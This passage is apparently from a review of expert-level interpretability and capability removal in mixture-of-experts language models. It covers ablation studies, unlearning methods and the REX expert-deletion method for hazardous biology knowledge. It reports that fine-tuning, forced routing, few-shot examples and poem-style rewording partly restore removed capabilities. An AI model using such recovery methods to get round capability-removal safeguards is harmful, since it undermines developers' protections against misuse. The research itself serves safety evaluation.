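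About 3% to 4% of the wrong answers became right after ablation. Bandarkar and colleagues infer that when an ablation blocks the usual route to an answer, the model can sometimes reach the right one by another route. If so, the model probably also switches routes on some questions that it answers correctly both before and after ablation. The selected experts may have mattered for those answers too, in which case the 48% and 35.5% underestimate how often the method finds experts that the model normally uses.

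This is weak evidence for alternative routes, although they probably exist. The rate hardly depends on which experts are removed, and 1% to 2% of answers change between runs even without ablation. Some gains may occur because a disturbance changes a close decision or weakens a wrong answer that had been slightly ahead.

### Which facts the method can reach

The comparison needs both successes and failures, so it can't be applied to a fact that the model gets right in every language. Among facts that it gets right in only some languages, removing the experts worked much less well when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. The researchers speculate that such knowledge is more robust. There are also fewer failures to compare in these cases, so the test may have identified the experts less accurately.

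The researchers raised the selected experts' router scores in every language so that the model would use them more, but its answers didn't improve. They suggest that the experts depend on information from earlier layers, which is missing when the model fails. They describe the experiment as brief, so a better way of activating the experts might still work.

They also tried 11 English wordings of each question instead of 31 translations. Removing the experts found this way broke 34.5% of GLM's correct answers and 18.2% of Qwen3's, compared with 50.1% and 34.5% for translations. The method can therefore work within one language, so it is less likely to be detecting only experts for particular languages. But the models' success varied less between English wordings, so fewer questions qualified, and 11 versions give the rank test less data than 31.

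### Missing facts and failed recall

The result of the language comparison depends on why the model fails in some languages. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that multilingual models first retrieve a fact through mechanisms centred on English, then translate it in later layers. The model can fail to form the right English answer, or form it but fail to translate it into the target language. *PolyFact* (2026) gives an example in which a model ranks "London" highly in its later layers but fails to produce the Spanish "Londres".

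In a case like "Londres", the experts that retrieve the fact would run in both English and Spanish, so the comparison would cancel them out and pick experts that help express the answer instead. Leaving out the last layers should reduce this problem, though translation may begin earlier. If the model never forms the English answer, the comparison may find experts that retrieve the fact, or earlier ones that help identify what the question is about.

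Failed recall seems to be common. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the preceding text from the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction (who played at this club, and which club did this person play at). The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. When models designed for reasoning could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly.

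The definitions widen this gap, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one task out of two, but as known only if it succeeds on four out of four. But the gap is also wider for rarer facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, encoding fell only from 99.5% on the most popular pages to 94.5% on the least popular, while direct recall of encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. Obscure facts like those in the language comparison are therefore often encoded but hard to recall.

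A much smaller hint can also be enough. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English answers longer than one token, and it raised accuracy in all seven languages tested. Because the token gives away information, some corrections may just be better guesses. However, models continued a correct first token more confidently than an incorrect one of the same answer type and prior probability, which suggests that they can distinguish the correct token even when they fail to produce it.

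The same distinction applies when removing experts makes an answer disappear. The model may still store the fact but fail to retrieve it. Giving the ablated model the first token of the answer, or the passage that normally precedes the fact, would help show whether the fact is gone or just harder to retrieve.

### Restoring one expert's contribution

Lu and colleagues damaged a model's recall of a fact, then restored one expert's contribution to measure how much of the correct answer's lead returned.

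One of their prompts is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They measured the logit difference between the correct next token, "Virginia", and a chosen wrong one, "Milan". They ran the prompt normally and recorded each expert layer's output, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject, "Virginia State Route 33". Across their Qwen3 test facts, noise of this strength lowered the logit difference by about 5.7 on average. In the noised run, they replaced one expert layer's output at the last position of the prompt with its output from the normal run. They call the resulting rise in the logit difference the layer's rescue.

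To measure a single expert's rescue, they added to the noised layer's output the vector

δ = c(normal) − c(noised)

where c is the expert's output multiplied by its routing weight, or zero if the router didn't select it. The routing stays fixed.

The experiment used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice. An expert qualified only if the router selected it for at least half of the facts in the first group. This guards against choosing an expert that helped once by luck, but it also prevents the search from finding an expert specialized for one fact.

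In Qwen3, the search selected layer 44 and, within it, expert 69. On the test facts, restoring the whole layer raised the logit difference by 0.901, and restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% as much. The expert's specificity is its rescue (the increase from restoring it) minus the average rescue of other experts that the router selected in that layer for the same prompt. It was +0.400, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.276 to 0.533. Expert 69 ranked first in all 25 combinations of data split and selection threshold that the researchers tried.

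These figures are shares of a small recovery. Noise had caused a drop of about 5.7, of which restoring layer 44 recovered roughly a sixth and restoring expert 69 roughly a twelfth. The right token's probability rose for 67% of the facts, but that token never became the model's top prediction. A small effect is expected because every other layer and position remains damaged.

The effect also depends on the kind of fact.

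| What the prompt asks for | Test facts | Average rescue by expert 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | 5 | 1.39 |
| Administrative region | 6 | 1.24 |
| Country | 6 | 1.07 |
| Headquarters | 5 | 1.01 |
| Citizenship | 9 | 0.83 |
| Native language | 12 | 0.43 |
| Continent | 6 | 0.29 |
| Position | 6 | 0.04 |
| Genre | 7 | 0.02 |

The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that expert 69 helps the model name places and countries. The router selected it for 116 of the 128 test facts, so it can't be specific to any one of them. But it does more than promote place names in general. When Lu and colleagues added expert 69's vector from a different fact, the average rescue was −0.032, so the expert's output must vary with the question in a way that helps the right answer. Swapping vectors only between questions of the same kind, such as two about countries, would show how much of that variation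 is specific to the individual fact.

Mixtral gave a different result. The search identified expert 6 in layer 19, which raised the logit difference by 0.099 on the test facts. Its specificity was −0.175, so it helped less than the expert that ran beside it. But the pair of experts that the router selected outperformed other pairs from the layer by 0.303 on average.

That comparison is biased towards the selected pair. Under fixed routing, an expert that is inactive in both the normal and noised runs has a δ of zero. In 58 of the 128 cases, the noise didn't change which two experts ran, so 15 of the 27 alternative pairs contained only inactive experts and couldn't have any effect. A fairer comparison uses the other 70 cases and draws the alternative pairs only from experts that were active in at least one of the two runs. The selected pair still did better, by 0.176. So the signal in Mixtral's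 layer depends on which pair runs, but doesn't come mainly from the expert that the search picked.

### Need, contribution and storage

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a single expert can matter for a fact, but they measured different things.

| | Bandarkar and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Make up to 25 experts unselectable throughout the text | Restore one expert's output at the last position of a damaged run |
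| Other experts | The router picks replacements | Selection and weights stay fixed |
| Measure | Whether the written answer is still right | Logit difference between two tokens |
| What a positive result shows | The model needed the set to answer this question | The expert's output favours the right token |

The searches couldn't have found the same expert in Qwen3, because Bandarkar and colleagues didn't search the part of the network that contains layer 44. They also tried to discard experts that help with many questions, whereas Lu and colleagues looked only for such experts.

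An expert can also pass only one of the two tests. A redundant expert may pass only the restoration test, while an expert that must act together with others may pass only the removal test. A similar dependence on other parts of the model could explain why the attempt to activate the selected experts failed. Running both tests on the same experts and facts would show how often the experts needed for a fact are also the ones that contribute to it.

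Saying that an expert stores a fact is a further claim. If its weights hold the fact, changing them should change the model's answer however the question is phrased, but should not change its answers about other facts. Work on dense models gives two reasons to doubt that removal or restoration experiments can establish this.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used restoration to measure how much each layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, contributed to 652 facts, then rewrote each fact by editing the weights of various layers. If restoration finds where a fact is stored, its results should help predict where edits work best. But the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded in nearly every layer they tried, including ones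 where restoration had little effect. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that a fact is stored in the edited layer either, because new weights can override an answer that originates elsewhere.

The other reason is that the apparent location of a fact can change with the wording of the question. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) searched for the neurons responsible for a fact, using several phrasings of the same question. For 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B, all three search methods found neurons that overlapped very little between phrasings. Erasing the neurons found for one phrasing of such a fact hardly affected the answers to the others. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings affected more of the answers, but more than doubled the model's perplexity. The experts that Bandarkar and colleagues found might likewise be specific to how a question is asked, although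 removing them did block the answer in every language for 18% of GLM's questions.

*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with editing a mixture-of-experts model. The layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so changing it through one expert with a routing weight of 1/8 requires changing that expert's output by eight times as much. An edit, like an ablation, can also change the routing in later layers. The paper's method divides each edit among several experts and restricts it to directions that leave the outputs for a set of other prompts unchanged. It rewrites facts more successfully than methods adapted from dense models, but this doesn't show that the original facts were spread over the same experts, because the method divides edits by design.

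### Do mixture-of-experts models spread facts more widely?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, argue that they do. They compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same lab, on 906 short prompts covering twelve kinds of relation. They scored each neuron and attention head by how much its output raised the log-probability of the right answer. Then they masked the highest-scoring ones and measured how often the right answer stayed among the model's top ten.

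| Masked | Drop in OLMoE | Drop in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| Top ten attention heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

The contrast is large, and it is more striking for the attention heads because ten heads are a much larger share of OLMoE's 256 than of OLMo-7B's 1,024.

The neuron result is harder to interpret. OLMoE runs only an eighth of its routed neurons for each token, so some of the masked neurons may have been idle on a given prompt, whereas OLMo-7B runs all of its neurons for every token. The models also differ in depth, and OLMoE trained on twice as many tokens, with more code and mathematics. The researchers acknowledge the difference in data as a possible confound. With only one model of each type, the comparison can't isolate the effect of having experts.

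Another measurement in the same paper points towards concentration. As training progressed, the 1% of neurons that gained most in importance accounted for 49% of all gains in OLMoE, compared with 26% in OLMo-7B. OLMoE may have a small group of very useful neurons and still cope better than OLMo-7B when they are masked, if its remaining neurons can do more of the same work. The experiment also masks neurons regardless of which expert they belong to, so it doesn't show whether the neurons that matter for one fact are in a few experts or scattered across many.

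## Can a capability be removed by removing experts?

Deleting experts from a finished model has not yet removed a capability cleanly. The most thorough attempt, a method called REX, lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on a hazardous biology test from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing scores 25%. But removing experts produced only about two fifths of that drop. The rest came from ordinary unlearning, which retrains weights that stay in the model. Developers get closer to clean removal if they first train the model so that the capability depends on experts they can remove.

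### What success requires

Suppose a developer wants to release the weights of a model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The model must lose that capability but keep its other abilities, including legitimate biology. It must also keep its safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, which may depend on only a few experts. The capability must not return when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a chosen set of examples) for an ordinary purpose, which anyone can do once the weights are public.

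Most of the experiments below measure the loss of a capability with WMDP, a set of four-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and measure what remains with MMLU, which covers academic subjects. A model that scores near 25% on WMDP, the score expected from guessing, may still store the knowledge but fail to retrieve it. Fine-tuning helps test for this. If the score recovers after training on text that doesn't contain the hazardous knowledge, most of that knowledge was probably still in the weights.

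### Why deleting experts from a finished model falls short

Many experts are used for several domains, so deleting every expert used for biology would also damage the model's performance in chemistry and medicine. Deleting only the experts used more for one domain than for others leaves most of the capability intact, as Dong and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1.

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) applied a stricter test, with criteria fixed in advance, to Command A+, a large open-weight model. For each subject, the researchers masked the 16 experts whose use rose most on that subject. They counted the set as modular only if masking it did clearly more damage to the subject than masking 16 random experts, and at most a third as much damage to anything else as to the subject. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under this test. The verdict also depended on whether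 the researchers measured damage by accuracy, by the loss on the question or by the loss on the correct answer.

The rest of the model can often make up for the missing experts. The router sends tokens to other experts instead, and the model may have other ways to retrieve the same fact. The attention layers and any shared experts also remain, and they were trained on the same text as the deleted experts. Deleting the shared experts too would damage everything else the model does.

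### Unlearning inside chosen experts

Unlearning tries to make a model lose knowledge by training it further. It usually minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L(forget) + λ L(retain)

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the target text, such as papers about dangerous viruses. The second rises if the model gets worse on general text, and λ sets the balance between them. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the first term is just the loss on the target text with its sign reversed. Another common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal vectors instead:

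L = ‖h(target) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(general) − h₀(general)‖²

Here h is a token's vector at one chosen layer, h₀ is the same vector before unlearning, u is a random direction and c is a fixed length. RMU pushes the vectors of all target tokens towards the same meaningless vector and keeps those of other tokens close to their original values.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *SEUF* that these unlearning methods did unusual harm to mixture-of-experts models. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score from 42% to 30%, but also lowered its MMLU score from 60% to 34%. As unlearning went on, the router sent the target text to fewer and fewer of the experts that had originally processed it. Zhuang and colleagues call this expert-selection shift.

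The shift in routing makes the model appear to have forgotten more than it has. Suppose expert A helps to answer a question about a virus and expert B doesn't. Training can raise the loss on that question by changing what A computes or by causing the router to select B instead. Rerouting leaves the information in A intact. It also causes the unlearning to alter B, damaging whatever B normally does, which would explain the fall in MMLU. Freezing the router's weights doesn't prevent the shift, because training still changes the earlier layers that produce the router's input. When only the experts were trainable, Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU score fell to 32%.

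SEUF restricts the unlearning to a single expert in the whole model and makes sure that the expert keeps running. It first averages each expert's routing weight over a sample of the target text and picks the expert with the highest average. Then it trains only that expert and its row of the router, with an extra penalty called an anchor loss:

L(anchor) = ‖g − a‖²

where g lists the router's weights for all the experts in the layer, and a is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. The penalty therefore pulls the target text towards the chosen expert. With gradient ascent on Qwen1.5-MoE, SEUF reached about the same WMDP score as before, 30%, but kept MMLU at 50%.

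Training more experts to forget led to lower MMLU scores. At the same level of forgetting, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 51% on MMLU after unlearning in one expert, 47% after unlearning in six experts from one layer, and 26% after unlearning in six experts from different layers. Unlearning in shared experts as well as the single routed expert lowered the score to 36%.

An expert that learns to write a disruptive vector whenever it processes the target text can spoil the answer wherever the knowledge is stored, so a lower score after unlearning doesn't show that the expert held the knowledge. When Zhuang and colleagues applied RMU to a randomly chosen expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the WMDP score fell to 27%, slightly lower than the 29% they got with the expert SEUF chose. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the expert SEUF chose did much better, with a score of 25% against 35% for the random expert.

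### Two responses to the shifting router

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, replace SEUF's penalty with a hard constraint on the router. Since an expert's score is the product of its router row and the token's vector, GRIP allows a change u to expert j's row only if

u · x = 0 for retained tokens x that used expert j

and, for retained tokens that didn't use it, only if the change is too small to bring the expert into the top k. Exact enforcement over all the retained text would cost too much, so the method applies the constraint to one small batch at a time. A cheaper version runs ordinary unlearning first and then solves for the router weights that best restore the original scores. The two versions take 1.71 and 1.21 times as long as unconstrained unlearning.

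Zhu and colleagues compared the experts selected for each retained token before and after unlearning. Their stability score is the number of experts in both selections divided by the number in either. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score fell as low as 0.21 without a constraint, but was about 0.9 with SEUF and at least 0.94 with GRIP. When RMU was the unlearning method, accuracy on retained knowledge was 35% without a constraint, 58% with SEUF and 65–66% with GRIP, at similar levels of forgetting.

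However, the stability score covers only retained text, and the constraint leaves some freedom to reroute the target text. Suppose the retained tokens that use an expert all have the vector (1, 0), and a target token has the vector (0.6, 0.8). An unconstrained change of (−0.5, −0.8) to the expert's row would lower the expert's score by 0.5 on the retained tokens and by 0.94 on the target token. GRIP would reduce the change to (0, −0.8), which would leave the retained scores the same but still lower the target score by 0.64, perhaps enough that the router would no longer select the expert for the target token.

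The more relevant test therefore forces target questions back through the experts the original router would have chosen. Zhu and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt, giving five example questions first and rewriting the question as a poem. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions.

| Unlearning | Normal | Original experts forced | Five examples | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
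| Unconstrained | 26% | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| SEUF | 25% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| GRIP | 24% | 27% | 28% | 29% |

Zhu and colleagues say that forcing recovered 11%, 8% and 3% of the forgotten questions. These figures match the rise in accuracy over all questions, so the true share recovered may be higher. The ranking is still clear, and it supports the view that ordinary unlearning leaves some knowledge in the model but stops the router from selecting the experts that hold it. Their main experiments don't test whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back.

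Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trace the damage to a different cause. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so its total training signal is

−p(forget) · G(forget) + λ · p(retain) · G(retain)

where p is the share of each kind of token that uses the expert and G is the average gradient from those tokens (the direction in which training would change the expert to raise the loss on them). If an expert processes 40% of the target tokens and 5% of the retained ones, the pressure to forget has eight times the weight of the pressure to preserve, with λ at 1. Raising λ for the whole model would overprotect experts that retained text already uses often.

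The TRACE method picks the experts with unusually high use on the target text, using the standard outlier cut-off of 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile. It trains only those experts and gives extra weight to the retained tokens that use them. The table shows the results for Qwen1.5-MoE, with WMDP averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

| Unlearning | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 59.5% |
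| Gradient difference, all weights | 25.6% | 23.0% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference, selected experts only | 26.6% | 57.3% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 58.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing which experts to train. Reweighting the retained tokens added less than a point here and about two points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The result also counts against SEUF's conclusion that one expert is best. Xie and colleagues suggest that a single expert has too little capacity, so SEUF needs more or larger updates to reach the same level of forgetting.

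All three methods retrain experts that stay in the model. None of them removes an expert.

### Training a model so that experts can be removed

A developer who controls the original training can assign knowledge to removable parts from the start. In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave each of eight domains, including court opinions, medical papers and product reviews, its own expert in every layer. During training, a document's source, rather than a learned router, determined which expert processed all its tokens. After training, the model could mix experts according to how well each one predicted the text so far.

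Gururangan and colleagues then disabled each domain's expert in a small model and measured perplexity on that domain. For comparison, they retrained the model with old books in place of the domain.

| Domain | All experts | Domain's expert disabled | Never trained on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
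| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Disabling a domain's expert raised perplexity on that domain by 83% as much, on average, as never training on the domain at all. This is much closer to real removal than anything researchers have achieved by deleting experts from an ordinary model. On web pages and one of the two news collections, the model did worse without the expert than if it had never been trained on the domain, so some of the rise may be general disruption rather than lost knowledge. Gururangan and colleagues warn that the attention layers and embeddings were trained on every domain, so disabling an expert can't guarantee that all knowledge of its domain is gone. They didn't test whether further training would restore performance on the domain.

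Later designs tie experts less closely to domain labels. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), a dataset's owner can withdraw it by removing the expert trained on it. Removing the news expert made the model worse at generating news. *EMO* (2026) uses no domain labels. Its router picks a pool of experts for each document and sends every token in the document to experts from that pool, so groups of experts come to specialize in different kinds of text.

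Methods that depend on labels have a weakness, because no one can find every dangerous passage in a training set. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of an ordinary dense model for the target knowledge. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. Text labelled as biology can change only the reserved part. The reserved part is switched off for some of the other text, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

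In a smaller bilingual model, unlabelled target text still mostly changed the reserved part. Once that part holds some of the knowledge, related text tends to use and reinforce it. Missed labels therefore do less harm with this method than with filtering, where a missed document trains the whole model.

Shilov and colleagues also tried to restore the Wikipedia model's knowledge of biology by training it on a mixture that was half biology. The model took 350 steps to match one that had never had biology removed, compared with 50 steps after RMU. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles also took 350 steps. These are small dense models, and the researchers measured loss rather than dangerous abilities. They also expect that putting the missing information in the prompt could temporarily restore a capability.

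*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the approach to several capabilities at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small feed-forward module to every layer for each restricted subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. The modules resemble experts, but the label on the training data, rather than a router, determines which one runs. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave results close to leaving the subject out of training. Removal also resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning did, though the test fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens of the removed subject. Roland and colleagues expect more training to restore part of the capability, as it can even in a model that never saw the subject.

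### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Few developers can afford to retrain a large model from scratch, so *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* adapts gradient masking to existing models. Its method, REX, adds new experts, trains the model to use them for hazardous subjects, and then deletes them. The researchers applied it to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, separately for biology and cybersecurity.

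REX first counts how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two, and these copies are the target experts. It then scales down the weights of the eight originals, by half for biology in Qwen3.5, so that they compete less with their copies. Setting those weights to zero would badly damage the model's general abilities.

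The next stage trains the target experts only on hazardous text, the original experts only on general text, and the router on both. The attention layers, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen. The router cannot select the target experts for general text, so the original experts learn to process it without them. Nothing in this stage reinforces the hazardous knowledge in the original experts.

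Two further penalties train the router. If z is the average share of routing weight that goes to the target experts, the first penalty in Qwen3.5 is

6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text

max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

so it disappears once the target experts get at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The second penalty applies to general text and keeps the score of every target expert below the score needed to enter the top k. For biology, this training raised the target experts' share on hazardous text from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models. Their share on general text stayed much lower, though it reached 20% in Intern-S2.

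This stage seems to do less than relocate knowledge, which is how the paper describes it. In four of the six runs, including the main one on Qwen3.5 and biology, the learning rate for the target experts was zero, so they remained slightly perturbed copies throughout. Training changed the routing and the original experts, while the copies only kept knowledge they already had.

After this training, REX deletes the target experts and their rows in the router. It then applies a light round of RMU to the remaining experts in three early layers to suppress what the deletion missed.

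### How much the deletion achieves alone

In the paper's main result, deleting the target experts lowers Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and its MMLU score by 2.9. Both figures compare the model after the RMU stage with the target experts put back and without them. The paper also reports ablations that separate the effects of the steps.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
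| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After relocation, target experts in place | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Target experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Target experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same, with target experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| RMU on the original, nothing deleted | 41.6 | 81.8 |

Deletion alone lowered the score from 83.2 to 62.9, which removed 35% of the original score above guessing. By the same measure, deletion removed 33% in Intern-S2 and 16% in Gemma 4. In Qwen3.5, RMU removed 71% without adding or deleting any experts, and RMU combined with deletion removed 87%.

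The last three rows also show why the 48.4 points overstate what the deleted experts held. Restoring the target experts brings the capability back almost completely, so they are nearly sufficient for it, but they are far from necessary, since the model still scores 62.9 without them until RMU damages the rest. Some of the recovery may not come from knowledge in the target experts. RMU alters experts only in layers 7 to 9, so once the target experts are restored, hazardous text can mostly bypass the altered experts in those layers and then use intact ones in later layers. Restoring the target experts in only those three layers would show how much of the recovery this explains.

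The choice of experts matters. In Intern-S2, deleting the target experts lowered WMDP-Bio from 79.4 to 64.3, while deleting eight random original experts per layer left it at 78.9 on average. Both deletions left MMLU at about 82. But random experts contribute less to biology performance, so this isn't a matched control. A more informative comparison would delete the eight source experts in each layer of the original model, with no relocation. Without it, it is unclear how much the extra training helps. Gradient masking alone, without the routing penalties or the mask on general text, left Intern-S2 at 68.4 after deletion, only about 4 points higher than the full method did.

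The final model kept most of its other abilities but lost some legitimate biology knowledge. It scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original Qwen3.5. More than half of that loss came from ten biology and health subjects, where accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. Accuracy on all other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%.

### Whether the capability returns

REX does best in the fine-tuning test. The researchers trained each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, from which they had removed the life-science material. They compared REX with nine standard unlearning methods, some of which wrecked the model's general abilities. Among those that left Qwen3.5 usable, RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score the most, to 44.1%. Fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%, although the training text contained little or no biology. REX's score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

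That last figure depends on an unusual procedure in which the researchers put the target experts back before fine-tuning, trained the whole model, and deleted the experts again afterward. Training on the hazardous subject could then change the target experts, and those changes would be deleted with them. The researchers also fine-tuned the model without putting the experts back. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores before and after fine-tuning.

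| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on the original | 41.6 → 78.8 | 33.3 → 81.0 | 48.5 → 71.5 |
| REX, fine-tuned without the target experts | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| REX, fine-tuned with them, then deleted | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

The bottom row covers the case where a developer finishes all the training before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the target experts, so the middle row is a better guide to what their ordinary fine-tuning would do. In Qwen3.5, this fine-tuning restored 30.6 of the 50.8 points that REX had removed. The model still scored well below the versions that had only RMU, so deleting the experts does make the loss more durable. The results were better for cybersecurity, where all three models scored about 36% after fine-tuning without the target experts.

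REX has not been tested against a determined attempt to recover the removed capability. The researchers did not fine-tune the public model on hazardous text, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology, and they did not reword the questions or supply relevant information in the prompt. They also did not fine-tune the bottom-row models again after the final deletion, as would happen after a model's release. Their comparison leaves out SEUF, GRIP and TRACE, so it doesn't show whether unlearning methods designed for mixture-of-experts models would have lasted longer than RMU.
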